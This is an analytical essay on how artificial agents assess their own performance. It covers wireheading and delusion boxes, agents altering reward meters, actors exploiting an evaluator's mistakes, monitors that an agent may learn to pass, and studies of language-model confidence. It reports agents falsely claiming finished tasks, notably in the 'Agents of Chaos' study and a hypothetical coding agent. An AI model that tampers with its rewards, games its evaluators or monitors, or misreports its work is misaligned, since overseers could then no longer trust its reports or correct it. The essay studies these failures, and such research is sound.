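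The robot's choice of flags looks like a judgement of its chances. Richens and colleagues give a more natural example, a maintenance robot that can repair a machine itself or fetch an engineer. If the repair is difficult, it should fetch the engineer. A robot that does this reliably behaves like Sosa's hunter, who passes up a shot beyond her range.

But the theorem doesn't show that the robot makes any judgement when it acts. Its programmer could have calculated the right flag for every k in advance and stored the answers in a table. An onlooker could recover the 80% from that table just as well, although the robot would only be looking up an entry. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes the model, not that the agent uses the model, for instance to plan. The monkeys that touched the screen harder when they were wrong also revealed information about their accuracy that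 they may not have used.

The recovered model also covers only part of what self-assessment would need. It gives the chance that a box stays up once the robot has placed it, which depends partly on how well the robot places boxes, but not the chance that the robot finishes a whole job. Richens and colleagues mention agents that have learned a good model but plan badly with it. Such an agent could not tell from the model alone that its planning was the problem. One could combine the model with the agent's policy to calculate how often the agent would succeed. An agent that did this would be assessing itself, but the theorem requires only that the agent have the information, not that it do the calculation.

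### When every plan fails

In *Agency in the Age of AI*, Swarup (2025) argues more directly that agents need self-monitoring. He imagines an adversary who tries to reduce an agent's power to act, perhaps by blocking its actions or feeding it false information. If the agent can't detect the attack, it may keep making new plans forever while the adversary defeats each one. Swarup concludes that such an agent effectively has no agency.

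The conclusion is too strong if it means that the agent doesn't act, since it does a great deal, even though all of it is futile. The practical point is better. An agent that replans must already detect that each plan has failed, but it can't judge its record over many plans and conclude that another plan of the same sort won't help.

The digger wasp is a famous example of capable behaviour without self-assessment. The wasp leaves a paralysed cricket at the entrance to its burrow, goes in to inspect, and comes out to drag the cricket inside. The naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a little way off during the inspection. The wasp brought it back to the entrance and went in to inspect again, and it did so about forty times in a row. Fabre also found wasps elsewhere that soon gave up the routine. The routine evolved in surroundings where crickets are seldom moved repeatedly, so the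 wasp loses little there by being unable to notice that the routine isn't working.

A programmer could prevent endless replanning with a simple rule, such as stopping after three failures. The rule works well if all the agent's tasks are about equally hard. If its plans normally succeed 80% of the time, three failures in a row have a probability of under 1%, so something is probably wrong. But if the agent also does harder tasks, where each plan has a 20% chance of success, three failures in a row have a probability of 51%, and the rule would make it abandon about half of those tasks when it only needed to keep trying. The agent needs an estimate of its chances on the current task to know when to stop. The programmer can supply estimates for familiar tasks, but the agent will have to make its own for unfamiliar ones.

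### Agents that improve themselves

Learning poses a similar problem over a longer period. Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Position* that agents can't keep improving themselves unless they assess their own abilities, decide what to learn and judge whether the learning worked. In most current systems, people fix these decisions in advance. Liu and van der Schaar argue that a fixed procedure can stop working when the agent moves to a new domain or outgrows the procedure. For example, a method that improves an agent's reasoning by checking final answers won't help teach it fine movements, and an athlete outgrows the simple corrections that helped her as a beginner.

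One of Liu and van der Schaar's examples is Voyager, an agent built on a language model that plays Minecraft. It keeps a library of learned skills and uses an assessment of its own abilities to choose what to try next. Voyager did better than versions that followed a curriculum designed by experts. But its method of learning each skill stayed fixed, so the comparison supports letting an agent choose its own tasks more than it supports letting an agent revise how it learns. Liu and van der Schaar acknowledge that establishing their broader hypothesis will take systematic studies.

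They also cite a finding that in some self-improvement loops, the agent's ability to solve problems outgrows its ability to check the solutions, and the improvement slows down. This is a good reason to want better evaluation, but not to expect the agent to provide it. Their argument is also limited to agents that have to keep improving. The chess network beat nearly everyone it played without improving after its training.

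### Declaring a task finished

Agents that work with email, files and other software have to know when they are done. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with such agents, often trying to make them misbehave. The agents were built on language models and could remember earlier sessions, send email and run commands on a computer. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the computer showed that it hadn't.

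The researchers selected eleven cases to illustrate different problems, so their study doesn't show how often false reports occur. The cause of a false report also can't be determined from the report alone. The agent may never have checked its work, may have checked and misread the result, or may have registered the failure and reported success anyway. Its self-assessment failed only in the first two situations. Still, these agents could act on computer systems, sometimes destructively, without reliably keeping track of whether they had done what they were asked.

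In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) propose tests that would measure an agent's self-monitoring separately from its success. An experimenter would change an ordinary task in a controlled way and compare the agent's behaviour on the two versions. Some of the changed tasks would be impossible, to see whether the agent notices without a prompt. Others would be harder or easier, to see whether its confidence and effort change to match. The experimenter would also ask the agent to predict how well it will do. Impossible tasks would need to be mixed with possible ones, because otherwise an agent that gave up on everything would seem good at noticing impossible tasks. Upreti and colleagues haven't yet run these tests, but they report that the sixteen language models in an existing benchmark, MIRROR, failed to predict their own performance on tasks that combine several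 skills.

Upreti and colleagues illustrate their approach with an imaginary coding agent that has to fix a failing test. The agent corrects the faulty line, but the test then fails in a different way. While dealing with the new failure, the agent accidentally restores the original fault, then reports that it has fixed the test without running it again. Upreti and colleagues blame the agent's memory, its planning and its lack of a rule for when to stop, rather than poor self-monitoring. They have a point, because a program that always ran the tests before allowing a report would have caught the mistake without the agent having to judge its own reliability. But this safeguard requires an existing test, which many tasks don't have.

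### Long tasks and new ones

Long tasks ought to make self-assessment more valuable, because errors accumulate. Suppose that a task has 150 steps, that an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and that one uncorrected error ruins the result. The agent will complete about 22% of such tasks. If it could detect and repair 90% of its errors, it would complete about 86%. Tasks in the TRIP-Bench benchmark can be about this long, requiring more than 150 tool calls. According to Upreti and colleagues, agents have succeeded on at most half of its easy tasks and fewer than a tenth of its hardest. Newer agents may do better, and the scores don't measure how many of the failures an agent could have caught.

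By the same calculation, the agent would also finish 86% of the tasks without checking anything if better training reduced its errors from one step in a hundred to one in a thousand. Long tasks therefore require either self-assessment or very reliable execution. Which is easier to achieve depends largely on how well the task can be anticipated in training.

An agent that relies on its training can still handle new situations. Nearly every chess game reaches positions that the network never saw in training, and it played them well because the rules and what counted as winning stayed the same. It is harder to train an agent for changes in the effects of its own actions. Richens and colleagues contrast their theorem with an earlier one about agents that can adapt to changes in their environment. Such agents need to know how one thing causes another, and Richens and colleagues show that this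 is strictly more than an agent needs to know to achieve many goals in an unchanging world.

Suppose the pads on the stacking robot's gripper wear down, so that a tall box now stays up only half the time. A robot that relies on its old policy will keep choosing as if the figure were 80%. If it kept a record and only five of ten tall boxes stayed up, that would be some evidence of a change, since at the old rate five or fewer would stay up only about 3% of the time.

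## Where to put the evaluator in an artificial agent

A record of fallen boxes helps the stacking robot only if something compares it with a standard and acts on the result. An engineer could build that evaluator into the robot's controller or keep it on a separate machine that the robot can't reach. The choice affects the robot's incentives as well as its accuracy. If the robot benefits from a good record and can alter it, altering the record may be easier than stacking the boxes better.

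### A standard the agent must not change

In *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig divide a learning agent into four parts. The performance element selects actions, and a critic judges the results by a fixed standard. A learning element uses the critic's feedback to change the performance element, and a problem generator suggests experiments. In their example, an automated taxi makes a quick left turn across three lanes of traffic. The critic observes other drivers swearing, and the learning element forms a rule against such turns. Without a standard, the critic could not tell that the swearing was a bad sign. Likewise, a chess program without a standard could detect that it had delivered checkmate but not that this was good.

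Russell and Norvig treat the performance standard as outside the agent, because the agent must not alter it to fit its own behaviour. If success depended on the agent's opinion of its performance, the agent could succeed perfectly by deluding itself, much as people decide they never wanted a prize they failed to win. Russell and Norvig therefore measure success by the state of the environment, though a designer can still choose the wrong thing to measure. A vacuum cleaner that scores points for the dirt it collects can do well by dumping the dirt on the floor and collecting it again. Awarding points for a clean floor instead removes that incentive.

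A standard is "outside" the agent here if the agent cannot change it, regardless of where the hardware is. Russell and Norvig count pain and hunger as hard-wired standards. These are inside the animal's body, but a hungry animal cannot choose to find starvation pleasant. A standard on a separate computer is not outside if the agent has the password that lets it change the standard.

### An actor and its critic

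In reinforcement learning, the word "critic" usually means something else. An actor-critic system has one component that chooses actions and another that learns to predict how much reward is still to come. Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson described an early version in 1983, which learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. Their problem was that failure came long after the movements that caused it. A critic helps by judging each movement as it happens, using the error signal

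δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the critic's estimate of future reward before the action, V(s′) is its estimate afterwards, and r is the reward just received. The number γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. If δ is positive, the actor becomes more likely to repeat the action and the critic raises V(s). If δ is negative, the opposite happens.

Suppose the stacking robot receives a reward of 1 when a finished stack stands, and γ is 1. Before the arm places the last box, the critic's estimate is 0.8. The arm sets the box down crookedly, and the estimate falls to 0.5. No reward has arrived yet, so δ is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, and the arm becomes less likely to place a box that way even though nothing has fallen. If the stack stands anyway, the next error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the critic raises its estimate for stacks with a crooked last box.

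Russell and Norvig's critic applies the standard, whereas the critic in an actor-critic system predicts rewards and can be wrong about them. The system therefore assesses its own progress by a standard that lies outside it. Engineers can remove the critic after training, because the actor can choose actions without it. The finished robot then keeps the skill it learned through self-assessment but no longer assesses itself.

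Rafiee and Sutton compared methods by who evaluates and who sets the standard, and found that a designer nearly always sets it. Their comparison can also help an engineer identify possible sources of false success. A supervised learner's labels are used during training, so the finished system has no score to influence. A symbolic planner checks its conditions against a description of the world, and a false entry in that description can be mistaken for success. A faulty or overheated sensor can give a control system a false reading. A reinforcement learner takes delayed results into account, so it can judge a long sequence of actions to be good because it ends in a false reward.

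Rafiee and Sutton include active inference, in which a system minimises the surprise it expects, among the attempts to move the standard for judging performance into the agent. This approach depends less on a reward set by a designer, but an agent whose only goal was to avoid surprise could achieve it by shutting off its sensors.

### A meter that counts diamonds

The incentive is easiest to see with an agent that makes diamonds, has a meter to count them, and can do only two things.

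| Action | Diamonds | Meter reading |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 1 |
| Alter the meter | 0 | 100 |

An agent that chooses the action with the highest predicted reading will alter the meter. It predicts both columns correctly but uses only the second to choose. Even if a failed attempt leaves the reading at zero, the agent will try to alter the meter whenever the chance of success is above 1%.

An agent will work if it predicts outcomes and scores them by its present goal, which is to make diamonds. It knows that it could make the meter read 100, but it gives the reading no weight. It would also refuse an upgrade that made it care about readings, because it can predict that it would then stop making diamonds.

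An actor-critic learner might alter the meter without predicting the effect of doing so. As long as it has only ever worked, its critic's estimate of the reading is 1, and it keeps working. If it alters the meter once by accident, δ is 100 − 1 = 99, and it becomes much more likely to do so again. An observer couldn't have told from its earlier good behaviour whether it was pursuing diamonds or readings, because working produced both.

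### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) generalises the altered meter to a "delusion box", which is any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. The paper considers four idealised agents that plan perfectly and differ in what they seek. No computer could run these agents, so the results describe incentives rather than the behaviour of any actual machine.

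The reinforcement-learning agent uses the box to give itself the maximum reward for good. Let P be its probability that a delusion box exists, and let r̄ be the reward it expects, on a scale from 0 to 1, if there is a box and it doesn't use it. The agent will start using the box no later than when

P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that expects half the maximum reward from honest work will therefore have switched to the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that one exists. This estimate is cautious because it assumes that, if no box exists, honest work would earn the full reward and trying to use a box would earn nothing.

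The goal-seeking agent, which has a goal instead of a reward, also uses the box. Its goal is a condition on its observations alone, so false observations satisfy it as well as true ones, and often sooner. The prediction-seeking agent, which aims to predict its next observation correctly, uses the box to produce a sequence it can always predict. This weakens the case that internal standards are safer, since the accuracy of an agent's own predictions is about as internal as a standard can be.

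Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box. It seeks observations it can't predict, and it can learn very little from a box running a program it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that only this agent behaves as its designers intended. But it would make diamonds only when doing so taught it something.

They add in a note that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would not prevent the problem. Presumably it could prove that using the box was worthwhile, because the box does increase the agent's reward. In a second version of the problem, the environment can also overwrite the agent's program. Under some simplifying conditions, the best reinforcement-learning agent then acts exactly like an agent that seeks only to keep its program intact. It can already give itself full reward, so it can gain more only by avoiding interruption.

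### Judging outcomes by present goals

The agent that kept working on its diamonds had a goal about the world, not just about its observations. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, describes a design in which the agent applies its present utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, to the futures it predicts. It chooses the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(h | a) U(h)

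Here h is a possible history of the agent's actions and observations, P(h | a) is the probability of h if the agent does a, and the sum is over all possible histories. A history in which the agent works and then reads 100 on the meter is different from one in which it turns the meter's dial and then reads 100, so U can assign zero value to the second. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent couldn't make this distinction, because its goal was defined without reference to its actions.

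Somebody still has to write U, and *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls this the main drawback of agents with a fixed utility function. Dewey proposed that an agent could instead be uncertain about U and learn it, by choosing the action with the highest value of

Σ P(h | a) Σ P(U | h) U(h)

The second sum covers the possible utility functions, and P(U | h) is how likely each one would be after history h. This agent judges a future by what it would believe about its goal in that future. *value learners and wireheading* explains why with the example of a drone delivering a sandwich to a customer who is equally likely to want ham or cheese. If the drone scored every future by its current beliefs, bringing cheese to someone who had just asked for cheese would be worth only 1/2, so the drone would gain nothing by asking. If it scored that future by what it would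 know after asking, the same delivery would be worth 1.

When the drone judges by a future goal, its rule for learning from evidence stays the same and only its opinion changes, so it isn't making the mistake that the diamond agent avoided by refusing the upgrade. *Value learners and wireheading* describes the update as an abstract process, not a physical one, so tampering with hardware doesn't count as learning.

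The rule can still be a bad one. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, works out when an agent that is learning its values has a motive to influence which values it learns, and gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that has no such motive. Suppose the sandwich drone can always deliver ham but can deliver cheese only 60% of the time, because the cheese shop is often closed. If it asks and then does its best, its expected score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. Now suppose it can talk the customer into saying "ham". If its rule treats a coaxed answer like a free one, coaxing scores 1 and the drone will coax. If the rule treats a coaxed answer as no evidence, the drone can only bring ham and be right half the time, for a score of 0.5, so it does better to ask honestly.

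*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* treats reward in a similar way, as evidence about the true utility function rather than as the thing to maximise. The agent can then take a reading of 1 from an untouched meter as evidence that making the diamond was worthwhile, but it should infer nothing from a reading of 100 on a meter it has just altered.

All these designs rely on the agent's model of the world. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts this but argues that an agent with an inaccurate model has simpler problems than self-delusion. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is a fair point about large errors, which tend to show up early, but small errors about what counts as a diamond may do no harm for years, until the agent considers a plan that depends on them.

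### Searching for the evaluator's mistakes

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that many proposals for controlling advanced AI are flawed because they have an actor search for plans that an evaluator will score highly. Plans that the evaluator overrates also score highly, so the actor is in effect searching for the evaluator's mistakes.

The more plans an actor considers, the more likely it is to choose one that the evaluator has scored wrongly. Suppose the evaluator wrongly gives 1% of plans a higher score than any correctly scored plan gets, and that its mistakes are independent of one another. An actor that considers three plans has about a 3% chance of finding at least one wrongly scored plan. With 100 plans the chance is about 63%, and with 1,000 it is more than 99.99%. If the actor finds such a plan, it will choose a wrongly scored one, because it picks the plan with the highest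 score.

Ordinary inaccuracy has a milder effect of the same kind, which decision theorists call the optimizer's curse. Suppose a thousand plans would all yield the same number of diamonds, and the evaluator's estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of five diamonds. The best-looking plan will seem about 16 diamonds better than it is. With only three plans, the exaggeration is about 4. Distrusting very high estimates can correct for this, but only if the size of the errors is roughly known.

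Making the evaluator's mistakes very rare is no protection, because an actor that understands the evaluator can search for them instead of sampling at random. Keeping the evaluator out of the actor's reach does not help either, because the actor can still find something that the evaluator will misjudge. Turner thinks Dewey's design has the same problem if the agent searches every possible plan for the one that its own utility function rates highest. Such an agent would not tamper with the meter, but it could choose a plan in which its function mistakes something else for diamonds.

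Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares only about doing what his mother would *evaluate* as working hard, and the other cares about working hard. At first they behave alike. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and the first child finds that she rates plans involving the gym teacher slightly higher. As he grows cleverer, he finds larger errors in her ratings, and eventually his plans have little to do with work. The second child has no reason to exploit these errors.

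### Planning from values

The second child is Turner's model for a better design, in which an agent's values influence its planning directly. In Turner's example, the boy arrives at school and meets friends who are talking about a video game. He predicts that if he stays he will daydream in maths. Because he cares about learning, the prediction bothers him, and he looks for a way out of the conversation. He asks a friend about a homework problem and starts to walk away. He has compared a few possibilities and picked one he thought good, but he wasn't trying to find the plan he would rate most highly. His high opinion of the plan was a by-product of wanting to learn.

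Critics objected that this agent still evaluates plans. It considers only two or three, but the process that suggests them could favour plans that the agent will overrate. The calculation above has the same weakness, because the 3% figure for three plans assumes that they are a fair sample. A planner that has learned from past scores to suggest high-scoring plans may not provide one.

Turner agrees that the agent evaluates and that it can fool itself. He accepts that the boy might read some popular neuroscience, conclude that brain surgery would improve his concentration, and ask a friend to perform it. He also thinks that one part of a mind can mislead another, as when someone who wants a gold-plated laptop tells himself that buying it will help the economy. But he claims that the boy isn't *looking* for such mistakes and will try to avoid them if he thinks about them. The first child has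 no reason to avoid his mother's mistakes, because he relies on them to get what he wants.

The more serious objection is that a trainer may fail to give an agent the right values. Suppose a trainer means to reward an agent for making diamonds but sometimes rewards it for pictures of diamonds. The agent may come to value pictures, and will then pursue them with all its ability. Nothing has gone wrong by the agent's own values, but from the trainer's point of view it is exploiting an error in its training, much as the first child exploits his mother's errors. One critic also imagined a boy whose values differ slightly from the second child's. He values difficult work for its own sake, so he enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades.

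The critics also thought that an outside evaluator needn't be perfect, only good enough that this particular actor can't exploit it. Another advantage is that its judgments can change. If the owner isn't sure whether she prefers diamonds or sapphires, an evaluator that reflects her uncertainty can give the highest score to a plan that helps her decide, while an agent with a fixed preference for diamonds will just make diamonds.

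Turner replied that values don't have to be exactly right, whereas a single badly overrated plan can be disastrous if the actor finds it. This seems right about agents that search very widely, but it doesn't show that slightly wrong values are harmless. An agent that makes a billion diamonds a day has reason to ask how much impurity a diamond can contain. If it keeps looking for cheaper methods, it will keep encountering borderline cases of its concept of a diamond, which it has to judge without help from its trainer.

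Both sides could agree about training. Someone can teach a simulated robot to do a backflip by rating its attempts, without defining a backflip. The trained robot may just do backflips without seeking high ratings, in which case the evaluator helped form its goal without becoming the goal. But as the meter example showed, good behaviour in training doesn't prove that an agent isn't seeking high ratings.

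### An evaluator inside or outside

Scott Wallace (2005) compared the two locations in *S-Assess*, before most of this debate. He assumes that an agent's knowledge is inadequate for its task, since laboratory testing can't cover every situation, and asks what a monitor could catch while the agent is working. An external monitor that approves plans in advance depends on the agent to report them honestly. One that watches the agent's actions doesn't need its cooperation, and it can watch several agents at once and enforce a rule on the whole group. But it can miss actions the agent hides, as well as errors in the agent's reasoning, and it usually finds an error only after the agent has made it.

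A monitor inside the agent can check the options before the agent commits to one, so it can prevent some errors. In Wallace's design, the agent first ranks its possible actions. The monitor then ranks them again by a separate set of constraints, and the program merges the two rankings, keeping as much of the agent's preferences as the constraints allow. Wallace wants the constraints to be simpler than the agent's knowledge, because otherwise whoever writes them is likely to make new mistakes. Although this monitor is inside the agent, its standard comes from outside and may conflict with the agent's preferences.

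Wallace says that an agent can't withhold its intentions from a monitor of this kind. That is true of a program that can't edit its own constraints and whose rankings the monitor can read. It is less certain for an agent that learns to pass the monitor, because the agent may come to rank its options in whatever way gets them past it.

Joining evaluation to action therefore protects mainly against mistakes the agent would want to avoid. An agent that cares about diamonds can use its own doubts, its knowledge of its plans and its memory of what went wrong to stop before it acts. If it cares about the wrong thing, though, it will check its work carefully by the wrong standard. Separation protects against an agent that would change the standard to suit itself. A separate evaluator with its own evidence may also catch mistakes the agent can't see, as the robot's weight sensor did. But the agent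 still has a motive to find plans that the evaluator overrates, and that motive becomes more dangerous as the agent gets better at searching.

The stacking robot could have both. Its controller could use its own estimate of whether a stack will hold, while a camera that it can't adjust counts the stacks still standing in the evening. If the engineer retrains the robot on the camera's count, some of the improvement will probably come from stacks that only look upright from the camera's position. To find out how much, she will need to check some of the stacks by a method that wasn't used in training.

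## When the agent's judgement and its action disagree

An agent that evaluates its own actions can act against its evaluation. The stacking robot's controller might estimate that a stack will fall and build it anyway, so the engineer has to decide whether the estimate should be able to stop the arm. The obvious reason to allow this is that the estimate would otherwise have little use. However, Agolli (2026) argues in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* that giving self-assessment this authority can make an agent worse, even when its judgements about itself are usually right. His argument is about withdrawing conclusions, but an agent can also withdraw a plan to build a stack.

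### Believing what one judges unjustified

In Agolli's main example, an AI agent reads the source code of some widely used software and correctly infers that one function has a security flaw. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, although it can't point to an error. This time the warning is misleading, but the agent has no way of knowing that. It accepts that its conclusion isn't justified and goes on believing it. Philosophers call this epistemic akrasia, which means believing something while also believing that one's present evidence doesn't justify it.

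A designer could remove conflicts between an agent's conclusions and its self-assessments in several ways. Under a *veto*, the agent gives up any conclusion that its self-assessment rejects. Under what Agolli calls an *echo*, the self-assessment approves whatever the agent keeps. The designer could also train the agent with a *reward for agreement* between the two and let training determine which one changes.

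Even philosophers who think akrasia is always irrational needn't favour the veto. Some hold that a credible warning removes the agent's justification, so the agent must give up the belief. They worry that an agent who kept it could reason that, since the function is flawed and its evidence suggests otherwise, the evidence must be misleading. It could dismiss any warning this way. Michael Titelbaum holds that nobody can be rationally mistaken about what rationality requires, so when the warning is misleading, the agent should keep the belief and give up its judgement about the belief. Others think the agent can keep both, because the source code can justify the belief while the warning justifies the doubt.

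The best defence of the veto, which Agolli takes from Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, avoids this dispute. An agent that can't tell misleading warnings from accurate ones has to treat them all alike, and when most are accurate it does better to obey them. To tell them apart, it would apparently have to be sensitive to errors it had failed to detect. Agolli replies that one part of an agent might be sensitive to errors that the assessing part misses, much as the typists' fingers slowed after mistakes the typists didn't report.

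### A thousand warned conclusions

Suppose an agent receives warnings about 1,000 of its conclusions, and only 100 of those conclusions are well founded, meaning that they came from sound reasoning. The agent gains a point for each well-founded conclusion it keeps, loses a point for each ill-founded one it keeps, and gets nothing for any it gives up. An agent that gives up all 1,000 scores zero, and one that keeps them all scores 100 − 900 = −800. Without further information, obeying the warnings is clearly better.

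Agolli then gives the agent an internal signal that is present for 95 of the 100 well-founded conclusions and for 45 of the 900 others. The agent keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, so it scores 95 − 45 = 50. Its self-assessment can't use the signal but has some evidence of its own, such as a fallible check of the disputed step in the reasoning.

| Signal | Check | Well founded | Ill founded |
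|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Favourable | 38 | 1 |
| Present | Unfavourable | 57 | 44 |
| Absent | Favourable | 2 | 19 |
| Absent | Unfavourable | 3 | 836 |

Of the 60 conclusions with a favourable check, 40 are well founded, so the self-assessment approves all 60 and rejects the other 940. It is right about 920 of the 1,000, because 40 of those it approves are well founded and 880 of those it rejects are ill founded. But it also rejects 101 of the 140 conclusions that the agent keeps. A veto would discard all 101, of which 57 are well founded and 44 are ill founded. That would leave 38 well-founded conclusions and 1 ill-founded one, and the score would fall from 50 to 38 − 1 = 37.

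The veto does so badly because it makes a difference only where the agent and its self-assessment disagree. The self-assessment rightly rejects 880 conclusions, but the agent has already dropped 836 of them because the signal was absent, so the veto removes only 44 more. The self-assessment wrongly rejects only 60, but the agent has kept 57 of these, since the signal is usually present when the reasoning is sound, and the veto removes all 57.

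Being right 920 times is less impressive than it sounds, since rejecting everything would be right 900 times and following the signal is right 950 times. A veto could do harm even if the self-assessment had the better record overall. If an agent wrongly dropped many sound conclusions, its self-assessment could have a good record because it caught those mistakes, yet still be unreliable about the conclusions the agent kept.

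However, the result depends on the scoring. If each ill-founded conclusion loses two points instead of one, keeping conclusions by the signal scores 95 − 90 = 5, and the veto raises the score to 38 − 2 = 36. The veto gives the higher score once a bad conclusion loses more than about 1.3 times the points a good one gains. Agolli acknowledges that he assumes equal weights, which would be strange for an agent that deletes files, and that his example shows only a possibility.

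An agent can also check a conclusion instead of dropping it. Agolli supposes that the agent can report its conclusions to other investigators, with the same points at stake, and that it can first verify any conclusion for a deduction of 0.2 points. If it reported the 101 disputed conclusions unchecked, it would score 57 − 44 = 13 points. If it checked them and reported only the sound ones, it would score 57 − 20.2 = 36.8. Checking the 39 approved conclusions would deduct 7.8 points and catch only one error. The self-assessment therefore helps the agent decide which conclusions to check, though it is a bad guide to which ones to drop.

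If the self-assessment could also use the signal, it would show that more than half of the disputed conclusions are well founded. It would then approve them, and the conflict would disappear. An engineer who discovered such a conflict would therefore do better to give the self-assessment the signal than to enforce its veto.

### Which of the two to correct

In another of Agolli's examples, the veto gives the right result. An auditing agent sees two ledger entries with the same identifier and concludes that someone paid an invoice twice. Identifiers in this ledger aren't unique, and the agent correctly judges its conclusion unsupported but keeps it anyway. Both this agent and the one that found the security flaw keep conclusions they judge unjustified, so the conflict alone doesn't show which of them is reasoning badly.

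Agolli compares two groups of 1,000 warned conclusions. In both groups, 100 conclusions are well founded, the agent keeps 140, and its self-assessment rejects all 1,000. The 140 include 95 well-founded conclusions in the first group but only 45 in the second. A veto lowers the first group's score from 50 to 0 and raises the second's from −50 to 0. An echo, which approves the 140, raises the number of correct self-assessments from 900 to 950 in the first group and lowers it from 900 to 850 in the second. A rule based only on the conflict treats both groups the same way, so it will make one of them worse.

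Rewarding the agent when its conclusions and self-assessments agree doesn't solve this problem, because it can earn the reward by changing either one. Once the two always match, the self-assessment adds no information.

Agolli instead proposes a principle called Comparative Authority. When an agent keeps a conclusion that it judges unjustified, its judgement is a reason to examine the conclusion but doesn't automatically require the agent to withdraw it. A designer who wants the judgement to force withdrawal needs evidence that this would help with the conclusions the agent would otherwise keep. The self-assessment should also have access to any reliable information that leads the agent to keep a conclusion, while retaining its own checks. It may warrant more authority over the agent's actions than over its beliefs. For example, an agent that still believes the security flaw exists can mark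 its finding as contested or postpone an irreversible step.

This advice is sensible but takes a lot of work to follow, because someone has to settle a fair sample of the disputed cases by other means to find out whether the agent or its self-assessment is usually right. Until then, the designer needs a default, and where mistakes are serious the calculation above supports the veto.

Agolli doesn't claim that any existing system is like the agent in his example. Such a system would need an internal signal that tracks whether its reasoning was sound, not just whether its answer was right, and he says no study has measured one. The signal would also have to keep guiding the system after a credible warning while remaining unavailable to its self-assessment. He suggests testing this by changing the signal, which should affect which conclusions the system keeps but not how it judges them. Changing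 the evaluator's record should do the reverse.

### What language models can tell about their answers

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) tested parts of this picture by comparing language models' verdicts on their own answers with those of a probe, a simple classifier trained here to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer was correct. The score is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. On trivia questions with Mistral-7b-instruct, a small model, the probe scored 0.85. The model's own verdict scored 0.74 when it concerned the exact answer and 0.66 in the plain version. On Winobias, a test of working out whom a pronoun refers to, the probe scored 0.92 and the model's verdicts scored 0.40 and 0.45, slightly worse than guessing.

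The comparison isn't quite fair to the model, because the probe was trained on answers marked right or wrong, whereas the researchers simply asked the model. On datasets it hadn't been trained on, a probe rarely did better than a method that used only the model's output probabilities. The probe therefore isn't detecting a general representation of truth inside the model. But the model's answers clearly didn't use all the information in its internal states. When Orgad and colleagues used the probe to choose among 30 answers to the same question, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points for some kinds of question that the model seldom got right.

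Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tested whether models use their confidence when deciding whether to keep an answer. They gave the model Gemma 3 12B two possible latitudes for a city and measured its confidence by the probability it assigned to its choice. Then they gave it an answer and an accuracy rate that they said came from another model, though no other model was involved. The more confident Gemma was, the less often it changed its answer.

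But a model can use its confidence to decide which answers to keep and still decide badly. Gemma needed far too much confidence to keep an answer it couldn't see. If an adviser is right 60% of the time and its errors are independent of the model's, the model should give in to contrary advice only when its own confidence is below 60%. Gemma usually gave in unless its confidence was above about 92%. Even when the adviser was right only half the time, which is no better than a coin toss on a question with two options, the threshold was 77%. Seeing its original answer made Gemma change it less often, in 13% of cases across all kinds of advice rather than 33%.

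In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence affects behaviour by letting four models decline multiple-choice questions, much as Hampton let his monkeys decline memory tests. The models tended to decline questions on which they had shown low confidence in an earlier round, when they couldn't decline. Because this correlation doesn't show that low confidence caused them to decline, the researchers then added a pattern of activity associated with high or low confidence to one model. Boosting confidence made the model decline less often, and suppressing it made the model decline more often.

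This is better evidence than a correlation. But Kumaran and colleagues derived the pattern by comparing trials where the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in declining was large with trials where it was small. The intervention may therefore have acted partly on the model's tendency to decline.

In the same study, the models stated their confidence in words in a separate pass. Stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the output probabilities did, but it still helped to predict which questions the models would decline. This fits poorly with Agolli's example, in which the information that guides keeping is unavailable to the self-assessment, because the models' explicit judgement and their behaviour seem to share some information. Agolli cites contrary evidence from Jiawei Wang and colleagues (2026), who found that models'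 stated confidence failed to guide their decisions to decline, even when the penalties for error made declining the best choice.

More direct tests of introspection also give mixed results. As Agolli reports, Jack Lindsey (2025) inserted representations of known concepts into models' internal states and asked the models about them. The most capable models he tested succeeded on about 20% of trials under the best conditions. Newer models may do better, but a designer could hardly base a veto on reports this unreliable. Felix Binder and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict their own behaviour and found that they did so better than other models trained on the same behaviour, though only on simple tasks. A model may therefore have some information about itself that an outsider lacks, even if its reports are often wrong.

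### Reviewing and rewarding one's own work

The simplest way to let a language model's self-assessment override its answer is to ask the model to review the answer and change it if it seems wrong. According to Agolli, when Jie Huang and colleagues (2024) did this without outside feedback, the models changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than they fixed wrong ones.

Reviewing its own answers can lower a model's score even when it is more likely to reject wrong answers than right ones. Suppose a model gets 80 out of 100 questions right, and on review rejects 10% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Even if it corrects every wrong answer it rejects, it loses eight right answers and gains six. A model that got only half the questions right would gain from the same review, losing five right answers and gaining fifteen. The better an agent is at a task, the better its self-assessment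 must distinguish right answers from wrong ones before the agent should act on it.

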